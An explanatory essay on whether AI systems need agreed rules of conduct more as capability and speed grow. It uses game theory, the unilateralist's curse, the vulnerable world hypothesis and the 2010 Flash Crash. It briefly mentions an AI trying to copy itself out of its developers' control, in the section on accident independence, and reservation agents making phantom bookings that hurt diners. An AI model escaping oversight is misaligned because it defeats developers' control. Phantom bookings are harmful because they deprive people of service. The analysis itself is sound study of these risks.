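# Do AI systems need agreed rules of behaviour more as they become more capable and change faster?

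## The claim and what it means

AI agents are programs, most of them built around a large language model, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They write and run software, look things up, use other programs and deal with other agents. More and more of them work in the same places, so what one agent does changes what the others can do. This raises a question that human societies also face, which is what rules the parties should follow in dealing with one another. Put simply, some writers on AI safety argue that the more a system can do, and the faster it changes, the more it needs rules of conduct agreed with others.

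When a weak AI system makes a mistake, people can usually repair the damage, but a very capable one might make a mistake so serious that nobody is left to repair it and the system itself is destroyed. Rapid change increases the risk, because last month's behaviour is a poor guide to how a system that changes every week will behave. The claim is comparative, so weak or slowly changing systems may also need rules, but less. It is also about what the systems themselves need. Whether people need AI systems to follow rules is a separate question, and probably easier to agree on.

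### Where the claim comes from

The claim has no standard source. The nearest statements are by mishka, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, who set out the general argument in 2023 in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*. Existential safety means safety from dangers that could wipe everyone out. Most work on it aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue human goals and values. mishka sees no reason why values imposed from outside would survive if AI systems keep rebuilding themselves into smarter ones and go through several "sharp left turns" (abrupt changes that leave earlier safeguards behind). mishka therefore looks for values that the systems would keep for reasons of their own.

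mishka proposes survival as a concern that could last as AIs improve themselves. The scenario is a rapidly self-improving "ecosystem" of superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more able than any human. mishka assumes that these AIs can communicate and that, on the whole, they care about remaining able to pursue their goals, and so about keeping the ecosystem going. They would speed up physics, and discoveries on the scale of relativity or quantum mechanics would bring technologies more radical than nuclear energy. For example, mastering quantum gravity might let the AIs do extreme things with space-time. A careless experiment, or a war fought with the new weapons, could then destroy all the AIs and everything else. The AIs would have to agree on how much to compete and collaborate, which experiments are too risky to run, and how to make sure that their smarter offspring take the same precautions.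 Because the whole community has an interest in getting this right, mishka thinks the concern has a good chance of lasting through self-improvement.

mishka makes shorter versions of the claim in comments on LessWrong, which the site lists under *All of mishka's Comments + Replies*. In an exchange there about humanity dying as collateral damage, mishka wrote that most of the risk comes from "a miscalculation which would be big enough to kill them [the AIs] as well". Under *Unpicking Extinction*, a post on whether human extinction would be bad, mishka suggested, more mildly, that an AI that pursues its goal without any slack probably harms itself in the long run. mishka also argues that very powerful entities can easily destroy themselves and everything near them if they are careless, so where several of them have conflicting interests, they seem to need some kind of ethics or a replacement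 for ethics. By allowing for a replacement, mishka concedes a good deal, since it might not be an agreement.

The physics is speculative, and nobody knows whether any experiment could do what mishka fears. The argument does not depend on this physics, but it does require a shared risk, meaning a danger that one party creates and all parties bear. Many of the dangers that people associate with advanced AI do not obviously qualify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges of very fast AI progress, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies to come. A bioweapon kills people but does not damage software, so it threatens AI systems only to the extent that they still depend on people to keep the power on.

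The claim does not depend on ill will either. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes a similar point about the danger to humans, tracing it to the power that superintelligence confers rather than to the chance that a "rogue" system escapes control.

The post by mishka covers speed in less depth, treating rapid change as part of the setting and drawing no separate conclusion from it. Bukatin (2024) comes closer to a conclusion about speed in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, conjecturing that a self-modifying system can more easily keep its invariants, the properties that stay true through every revision, when it changes gradually. One reason is that a new version that differs only a little from the old one is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over it. The paper's last section is headed "reliability should improve together with capabilities", but its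 remedy is to phase changes in slowly, which a system could do without agreeing anything with anyone. Bukatin does expect agreement on the invariants themselves, which AI systems, humans and other affected parties would work out together as they go, through a process that is itself fair.

### Rules of conduct and message formats

A behavioural protocol is a rule about what the parties may do, which they all know and expect one another to follow. An example is "Run no experiment of this kind until two others have checked the calculation." In computing, "protocol" usually refers to a standard for communication. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) defines agent protocols as standardised frameworks that set the rules, formats and procedures for structured communication among agents and between agents and outside systems.

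One such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to data and tools. The agent works out what information it lacks, and a client program sends the request in a fixed form to a server. The server fetches the data or runs the tool, and returns the result the same way. Another standard, Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), connects agents with each other. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities. A second agent reads the card, sends the first agent a task, and gets back the finished output.

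Neither standard specifies which tasks an agent should refuse. Two agents could plan a fraud over A2A using correctly formed messages. Rules of behaviour can also work without a messaging standard, as when drivers keep to one side of the road without exchanging messages.

Still, the two kinds of protocol overlap. Yang and colleagues say communication standards can help keep agents within safe limits, and A2A has built-in support for authentication and authorisation, so an agent can check which agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to do. Any rule of conduct needs such checks, because nobody can respond to a rule-breaker they cannot identify. A2A also lets agents keep their thoughts, plans and tools private, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to tell whether another agent intends to keep an agreement.

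### Conventions, norms and the prisoner's dilemma

Some rules need little enforcement because breaking them is against the rule-breaker's own interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) counts the side of the road among the local conventions that a self-driving car would do well to understand. It hardly matters which side drivers choose as long as they all choose the same one, and a driver who breaks the convention is likely to crash. "Everyone on the left" and "everyone on the right" are both equilibria, meaning that no party can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A convention is one of several possible equilibria that a group happens to have settled on.

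Other rules go against what each party wants to do. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, can each run a promising but dangerous experiment now or wait until someone has checked it. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead. So A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go ahead and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and when the two play it once, the only equilibrium is for both to go ahead. An unenforced promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each system would still gain by breaking it.

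Norms can change these incentives. A norm is a behavioural rule kept up by shared expectation and by the response to those who break it. Suppose that response lowers the violator's payoff by *p*. Going ahead against a partner who holds back then yields 5 − *p*, which is less than the 3 from holding back once *p* exceeds 2. Against a partner who goes ahead, it yields 1 − *p*, which is less than the 0 from holding back once *p* exceeds 1. Any penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the partner does. The penalty need not be violent; refusing to deal with the violator again may be enough.

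Dafoe and colleagues class norms as decentralised, informal institutions and legal systems as centralised, formal ones. They treat commitment, the ability to resist going back on an arrangement, as a further capability. In their traffic example, a car will make room for another to cross several lanes only if the other can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap.

A singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival, has nobody to agree with, so the claim applies only in a multipolar world, one with several powerful systems, none of which controls the rest. mishka assumes an ecosystem of this kind. The boundary between a singleton and a multipolar world may turn out to be blurred, because it is hard to say whether a system made up of many semi-independent copies should count as one party or as thousands. mishka has called our understanding of AIs that are not individuals "extremely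 rudimentary".

### Measuring the need

"Need" is a loose word, and a good part of the disagreement over the claim comes from its looseness. It can be pinned down as follows. For a given party, the need for a protocol is the expected loss without the protocol, minus the expected loss with it, minus what the protocol costs:

*N* = *L*₀ − *L*₁ − *c*

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the experiment game, let loss be the shortfall from 3. Each system gets 1 without a norm, a loss of 2, and loses nothing with a norm that works. If keeping watch on the other reduces what each system gets by 0.5, the need for a norm is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the reduction were 2.5, the need would be −0.5, and the two systems would do better without the norm.

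On this definition, the danger can grow without increasing the need for rules. For example, if systems grow stronger, the expected loss without rules might rise from 10 to 100, while the expected loss with them rises from 4 to 94 because the rules no longer catch the errors that do the harm. The difference is 6 both times, so the need is unchanged even though the danger has grown tenfold. The claim holds only if greater capability and faster change widen the gap between the two losses by more than they increase the burden of the rules.

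The definition also makes need depend on what the systems would do without an agreement, because *L*₀ is the loss that remains after they have done it. A system with excellent safeguards of its own has a low *L*₀, so a protocol adds little, however powerful the system is.

### Better off, willing, and safe for others

A reader who accepts the claim may think it answers any of three questions: whether the systems would be better off with a protocol, whether they would adopt one, and whether it would protect anyone else. *N* shows only whether the systems would be better off, judged from their own standpoint.

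Needing agreed rules does not mean that AI systems will adopt them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both systems would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither does. mishka's *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* relies on the "intrinsic self-interest" of the community of AIs, but individual AIs make the decisions, and each may gain by leaving restraint to others. The paper grants that humans have handled similar issues "with rather limited success". Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar problem with pandemics. COVID-19 killed millions of people and did damage estimated in the tens of trillions of dollars, yet, they wrote in 2020, the world struggled to prepare adequately, in part because of cooperation problems. States have to divide the cost fairly, report outbreaks honestly and keep to agreements about supplies in a crisis, when the pressure to break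 them is greatest.

AI systems might coordinate better than states. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, they might solve coordination problems better than humans because they can read one another's source code, or they might fall into "fratricidal conflict". The paper does not decide between the two.

A protocol among AIs mainly protects AIs. Others may benefit incidentally, since a ban on experiments that could destroy the planet would protect everyone who lives on it. But a pact to share out the planet's resources would protect only those who signed it, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperation can be used to exclude others. mishka separates the two aims, wanting AIs first to be able to at least solve their own existential problem, and second to include humans in a lasting way. The 2023 post says it is unclear why an ecosystem of AIs would care about human flourishing, and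 its hope depends on sentient AIs having an interest in a rule that covers all sentient beings.

### Two test cases and an objection

Grey goo refers to hypothetical tiny machines that consume living matter to copy themselves without limit. They are a natural test of the claim because a single careless release could ruin the world for everyone, including their makers.

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system might have reason to bargain with equally powerful rivals but no reason to spare anyone weaker.

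The main objection to the claim is that a system capable enough to cause disasters on this scale may also be able to keep itself stable by checking its designs, protecting its goals through each revision and shielding itself from the mistakes of others. Greater capability would then reduce the loss without a protocol, and the need for agreement could shrink as the system became more powerful.

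## Why greater capability can make shared rules more necessary

A more capable system can do more damage, but it is also better at predicting it. How dangerous the system becomes depends on which of these abilities grows faster.

### Accidents

Suppose that *n* systems each take *T* risky actions, and that every action carries the same independent chance *p* of a disaster that destroys them all. (In the previous section *p* stood for a penalty; from here on it is a probability.) One action ends safely with probability 1 − *p*, so all the systems survive with probability

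(1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ

If ten systems each take 100 risky actions, *nT* = 1,000. With *p* = 0.001, their chance of survival is about 37%. If better foresight cuts *p* to 0.0001, that chance rises to about 90%. So if greater capability brought only better foresight, it would make everyone much safer without any agreement.

More capable systems are also given more to do. If they take ten times as many risky actions while *p* falls tenfold, the chance of survival returns to 37%. Accidents can also become more severe. Suppose the worst accident does 10 units of harm with weak systems and 1,000 with capable ones. With 1,000 actions and the same two values of *p*, the expected harm rises from about 6 units to about 95, even though an accident is far less likely. Danger rises with capability only if the number and severity of risky actions together grow faster than *p* falls.

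Even then, the need for a rule may not rise with the danger. Take a rule that has a second system check every risky action and so halves *p*. Over 1,000 actions it does the following:

| Chance of disaster per action | Survival without the rule | Survival with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 95% |

The rule is worth most in the middle row. Reckless systems die with it or without it, and careful ones hardly need it.

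These figures assume that the accidents are independent, but they probably would not be. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers can justify deploying advanced AI, gives a similar formula for a developer's AI subsystems and calls it naive. For example, if developers saw one system competently trying to copy itself out of their control, they would watch all similar systems more closely, making the next attempt less likely to succeed. A rule requiring every party to report near misses would spread warnings in the same way.

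Shared flaws also change the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the systems share a blind spot that gives each action a 0.01 chance of disaster, and a 90% chance that they have no blind spot and run no risk. The average *p* is still 0.001, but survival is about 90% rather than 37%. But having such systems check one another's work would achieve little, since they would all miss the same thing.

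No general law determines how *p* changes with capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies racing towards systems that surpass human scientists. In the model, danger rises with capability and safety research reduces it. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan still places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of an 18-month race, when capability is rising fastest. These are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how safety knowledge can keep growing and still not keep up with the danger.

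### Private gains and shared losses

Foresight does not prevent a system from knowingly taking a risk. Suppose a gamble gives one actor a benefit *g* but has probability *p* of causing a disaster in which that actor would lose *V*. The actor expects to gain whenever *g* is greater than *pV*. If *n* actors would each lose *V*, the group's expected loss is *pnV*, which can exceed *g* even when the actor taking the gamble expects to gain.

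Let *V* = 100, *p* = 0.01, *g* = 2 and *n* = 10. A system that takes the gamble gains 2 and expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1, so its expected net gain is 1. The other nine each expect to lose 1 and gain nothing, so the group as a whole gains 2 and expects to lose 10. If all ten take such a gamble, each gains 2 but expects to lose nearly 10 from the ten chances of disaster, so each is almost 8 worse off even though none has miscalculated. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a shared disaster in place of the low payoff.

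Private and common interest conflict whenever *g* lies between *pV* and *pnV*, here between 1 and 10. If foresight cuts *p* to 0.001, the range becomes 0.1 to 1. A gamble worth 2 is now good for the group as well, but one worth 0.5 is now good only for the system that takes it. The top of the range is always *n* times the bottom, so foresight moves the conflict to smaller prizes without removing it. If the systems also have ten times as much to lose, the range is again 1 to 10.

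Greater danger can also make a rule unnecessary. Suppose *V*, *g* and *n* stay the same and only *p* changes. If *p* is below 0.002, the gamble benefits the group. If *p* is above 0.02, no system would take the gamble, because its own expected loss would outweigh its gain. A shared rule helps only when *p* is between 0.002 and 0.02.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a fuller model, in which two firms choose how fast to develop their technology. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms hold back out of self-interest. In the middle range, both racing and restraint are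 equilibria, so the firms might do well or badly depending on what each expects of the other, and an agreement could settle those expectations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states, arguing that a frontrunner that expects to win may still pause if it fears the catastrophe more than it values winning.

Rivalry has the opposite effect and raises *g*, because a party that holds back may lose the prize to someone else. In Gan's model, each company considers only the part of the added hazard that it would bear itself, and each races harder as the number of companies grows. With three companies and Gan's more pessimistic inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference. Its share is over 90% if the contest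 is removed before the shared hazard, and 65% when Gan averages over both orders.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. A common rule can also fail to slow the race. The accord on superintelligence that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before. The players in the model are companies, but the reasoning applies equally to AI systems that share a danger and compete for a prize.

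Much therefore depends on whether the parties have the same goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect coordination failures among systems with identical goals to become rarer as the systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But they warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when goals differ. Their low-stakes example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which few people would have the patience to do by hand. They add that AI might help settle conflicts by finding compromises or monitoring agreements.

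Early experiments with language-model agents have also produced mixed results. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models sometimes cooperate less, even when they lose nothing by helping. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) links the effect to the amount of a resource available per agent.

### Honest disagreement

A group can do something rash even when all its members want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all care about the common good but judge separately whether some act would serve it. Suppose that the act is in fact harmful, that each agent has an independent chance *q* of thinking it beneficial, and that any one of them can carry it out alone. The chance that somebody does is

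1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several agents can act alone, so that the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which an act has a true value of −1 and each agent's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the act worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The paper's historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia for sport in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits spread across the country and ruined large areas of farmland.

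Better judgement reduces this risk up to a point. Halving the typical error lowers *q* to about 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of four agents goes wrong falls to 9%. But about 30 such agents bring the risk back to 50%, and software is easy to copy. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, though, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to only a few independent agents.

A simple rule can greatly reduce the risk of harm. If five agents with the original 16% error rate each act on their own view, at least one takes the harmful step 58% of the time. If they follow a majority vote, that falls to 3%. Even letting the tallest agent decide, a deliberately silly example from Bostrom and colleagues, lowers it to 16%. In a real case, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research and kept to it until they settled on safety guidelines the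 following year.

Sufficiently rational agents can manage without a vote or any communication. Each recognises that if it were the only one in favour of acting, its estimate of the act's value would probably be too high, so it requires stronger evidence before acting. In one of the paper's examples, where an act is as likely to be good as bad, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold should rise to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

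The paper expresses doubt that people can do this reliably. Very capable AI systems might, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built on the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another. That counts against the claim, because capability would replace explicit agreement. But each agent would still have to know how many others there are, how prone they are to error and that they are applying the same threshold, so the agents would be following something very close to a norm.

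Conformity can also prevent beneficial actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone because it usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra recklessness did them good. A good track record is weak evidence where a single error could kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to record the failure.

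### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes a broader argument about technology that includes accidents, bad incentives and disagreement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which there is limited policing, limited global governance and a wide spread of human motives. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

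A technology can carry a risk that nobody has spotted, which Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. If they had been wrong, better coordination would not have prevented the disaster, because every party would have trusted the same calculation and agreed to go ahead.

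Suppose the calculation had shown a 1% chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. Bostrom thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project might have run the test anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He classes this as Type-2a, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something that could devastate civilisation, and suggests in a footnote that a race to build superintelligence could be a real case. Type-2b covers damage from many small actors, as in a more severe version of global warming. A binding agreement could solve both problems, whereas one actor's caution may help little with Type-2a and would do almost nothing for Type-2b.

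Bostrom illustrates a type-1 vulnerability by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would probably use one, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, and no agreement would restrain somebody who does not mind dying. Bostrom proposes surveillance strong enough to catch them beforehand. AI systems might not have such varied motives if developers trained them all in much the same way, but a single faulty system with enough power would pose the same problem.

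The hypothesis only partly supports the claim. It concerns a threshold that technology may cross, so it does not imply that the need for rules rises steadily with capability. A vulnerability can also close once defences become good and cheap enough.

### When other parties push back

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) examines the danger that comes from how others respond to a powerful system, rather than from the system's act itself. It calls a system "solipsistic" if it is designed as though the world were a fixed source of data, without other parties that react. In its hypothetical example, three rival reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Although every system does its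 job perfectly, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

The paper's central idea is the self-undermining property: the harder a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster others change their behaviour and make those patterns useless. Formally, let *J*_train be the system's expected reward on past data, when the others behave as they used to, and *J*_deploy its expected reward once they have responded. The property holds at a given setting of the system if

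∇*J*_train · ∇*J*_deploy < 0

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest improvement. A negative product means that the small change which most improves the training result makes the real result worse.

Trivedi and colleagues say that weak systems prompt small adjustments from others, while more capable systems exploit others more deeply, which gives those others stronger reasons to adapt and makes their changes more abrupt. If this is right, the most capable systems have the most to gain from agreeing on rules with the parties around them.

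The appendix offers a proof that the property can arise, on four assumptions:

- The other parties make their best response to the system.
- Their responses change smoothly as the system changes.
- If the others stood still, a change that improved the training result would improve the real result too.
- The others' adaptations harm the system.

The property then holds if the responses are strong enough. The proof splits the effect of a small change into a direct gain, *a*, and a loss from the others' reactions, *br*, where *r* is the strength of the reaction and *b* is the harm per unit of reaction. The total effect is *a* − *br*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the system gains 1 when *r* = 1 and loses 1 when *r* = 2.

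If the assumptions hold, this result follows almost immediately, because a large enough loss outweighs any fixed gain. (The proof also needs the reactions to move in the harmful direction, which the wording of the fourth assumption implies but its formula does not guarantee.) But the claim about capability does not follow, because capability appears in none of the four assumptions. The proposition treats a strong reaction as the sign of aggressive exploitation. It shows that strong reactions hurt, but not that more capable systems provoke stronger ones. Capability might also increase the direct gain. If *a* rises from 3 to 10 while *r* rises from 1 to 2, the system's net gain increases from 1 to 6.

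A capable system might also predict the reactions and allow for them. The paper argues that past data contain no precedent for a world with the new system in it, that a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts, and that there are too many possible combinations to model. It cites financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. These are good reasons to doubt that prediction will remove the problem altogether, but they do not show that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable.

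Even where the property holds, rules may not be needed. If others push back in a way that leaves a system worse off whenever it exploits them, and the system learns this, it has a reason to stop without any agreement. The pushback then works like the penalty that enforces a norm. The restaurant case is different because the reactions hurt everyone, including diners who did nothing wrong, and a rule against phantom bookings would leave most of them better off. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to build institutions into AI systems and to test systems against others that adapt. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) sets out to test directly how often such rules succeed where extra capability would not, which is still an open question.

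### A single dominant system

Private gain and shared loss conflict only when there is more than one party. If a single system held everything the ten systems in the earlier example held, its stake would be 1,000. The same gamble would still bring in 2, but the expected loss would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the system would decline. When *n* = 1, the private threshold *pV* equals the group's threshold *pnV*. There would also be no more optimistic rival to overrule the system's decision. So if growing capability ends with one system in control, however that happens, the need for agreed rules might rise for a while and then disappear.

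This reply seems correct about incentives but not about accidents, because one system that takes 1,000 risky actions has the same 37% chance of survival as ten systems that take 100 each. A dominant system would also consider only its own losses, just as the common rule in Gan's model benefits the companies but does not account for harm to everyone else. If the system ran as many copies that each had something of their own to gain, the original conflict would recur among them.

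Trivedi and colleagues discuss a related argument, that one well-aligned system would be safer than a poorly understood crowd of them. They object that a single system would still have to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms that react to it. This does not fully answer the argument, since a system that others can seriously damage is not yet dominant. Their stronger objection is that a lone system is a single point of failure, with nobody to catch its mistakes. The voting example gives a sense of how much this matters. A single judge is wrong 16% of the time, but a majority vote of five equally fallible, independent judges is wrong only 3% of the time.

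## Why fast change makes rules both more useful and harder to keep

The harm a faulty system can do depends on its speed as well as its power. A dam can hold enough water to flood a valley, but it ages slowly, and engineers usually have years to find a crack. A trading program has far less power, yet it can do its damage before anyone notices a fault. Suppose each action of a faulty system does harm *h*, the system takes *a* actions per minute, and people need *m* minutes to stop it. The total harm is *h* × *a* × *m*. Making the system ten times faster therefore increases the total harm as much as making each action ten times more harmful, unless people also learn to respond ten times faster.

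Many rules of conduct grow by trial and error. Someone does harm, others object or retaliate, and after enough repetitions everyone knows what to expect. This works only if the first mistakes are survivable and roughly the same parties keep facing the same sort of situation. Fast systems get plenty of repetition, but they may cause a disaster on the first try or become quite different systems by the tenth. In either case, they need a rule in place beforehand.

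### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months working out why. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings.

Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

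High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand at a time, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. Their trading in those minutes also raised total volume, and because the selling program was tied to volume, it sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%.

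At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the journal version of their study, that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade, and that the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to climb, even though the selling program kept selling until about 2:51.

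Individual shares fared worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to switch off when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened. Each firm was being prudent, but so many switched off at once that hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes. Market makers, which are firms that commit to quoting prices for both buying and selling, used them to meet that obligation without intending to trade. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

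The regulators' staffs concluded that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw together. Firms' own safeguards therefore helped to empty the market, whereas a pause that applied to everyone appears to have helped steady it. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back, but CME owns the exchange, and a single afternoon can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The explanation is plausible because a trader who knows that nobody else can trade for five seconds loses nothing by stopping to think.

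*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) finds that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants. According to the journal version, they did not change how they traded when prices fell. Habits that did little harm on an ordinary day became dangerous when the market was short of buyers. The paper recommends short pauses in trading followed by a coordinated reopening, so that firms cannot gain by being first.

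### How well trading halts have worked

The SEC approved the first new halts on 10 June 2010. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every American market would stop trading it for five minutes. Halts for the whole market had existed since 1988, but nothing on 6 May had triggered them. The exchanges revised the rules for these halts in 2012. All share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

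The 7% rule came into play four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without doing harm. The working group was made up of the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so the rule-makers were largely judging their own rule. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't by itself mean the halts failed, since a halt is meant to give people time to think and could not end the pandemic. But we can't tell from closing prices how those days would have gone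 without a halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), however, finds that prices become much more volatile as the market nears the point that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. The paper calls this the "magnet effect". China had market-wide halts on 4 and 7 January 2016, and *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that they failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of fair prices. A shared rule can evidently make things worse if its trigger is set at the wrong level or traders rush to act before it takes effect.

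The case supports common rules more than it supports agreement among the parties. The exchange imposed the five-second pause, which did not depend on trust between the trading programs or on their having information about why trading had stopped. The pause was also automatic and in place before the crash. The crash and recovery took 36 minutes, but regulators needed five weeks to approve the first new halts and about two years to approve the revised market-wide rules. Both would have come too late to prevent permanent damage.

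### When repeated dealings can sustain cooperation

Where no exchange can impose a pause, the parties have to enforce the rules themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two systems that meet only once will both go ahead with their dangerous experiments. If they expect to meet again, each has something to lose by cheating. The payoff for going ahead alone is *T* (5 in that example), the payoff when both hold back is *R* (3), and the payoff when both go ahead is *P* (1). Suppose each system holds back until the other goes ahead, and then always goes ahead too.

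Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a system gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Holding back for ever is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because going ahead every time is still an equilibrium. The systems also need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

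Change matters because the relationship may not last. One system might be shut down, or become so strong that the other's actions no longer matter to it. If the relationship has a chance *s* of surviving each round, future payoffs count for less, and δ*s* replaces δ in the condition.

Suppose δ is 0.9 per deal, the systems deal with each other once a week, and the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each week. The table shows what happens if change, dealings or both become ten times faster while δ per deal stays the same.

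| | Chance of surviving to the next deal (*s*) | δ*s* | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly deals, original rate of change | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Change ten times faster | 0.35 | 0.31 | No |
| Deals ten times more frequent | 0.99 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Both ten times faster | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |

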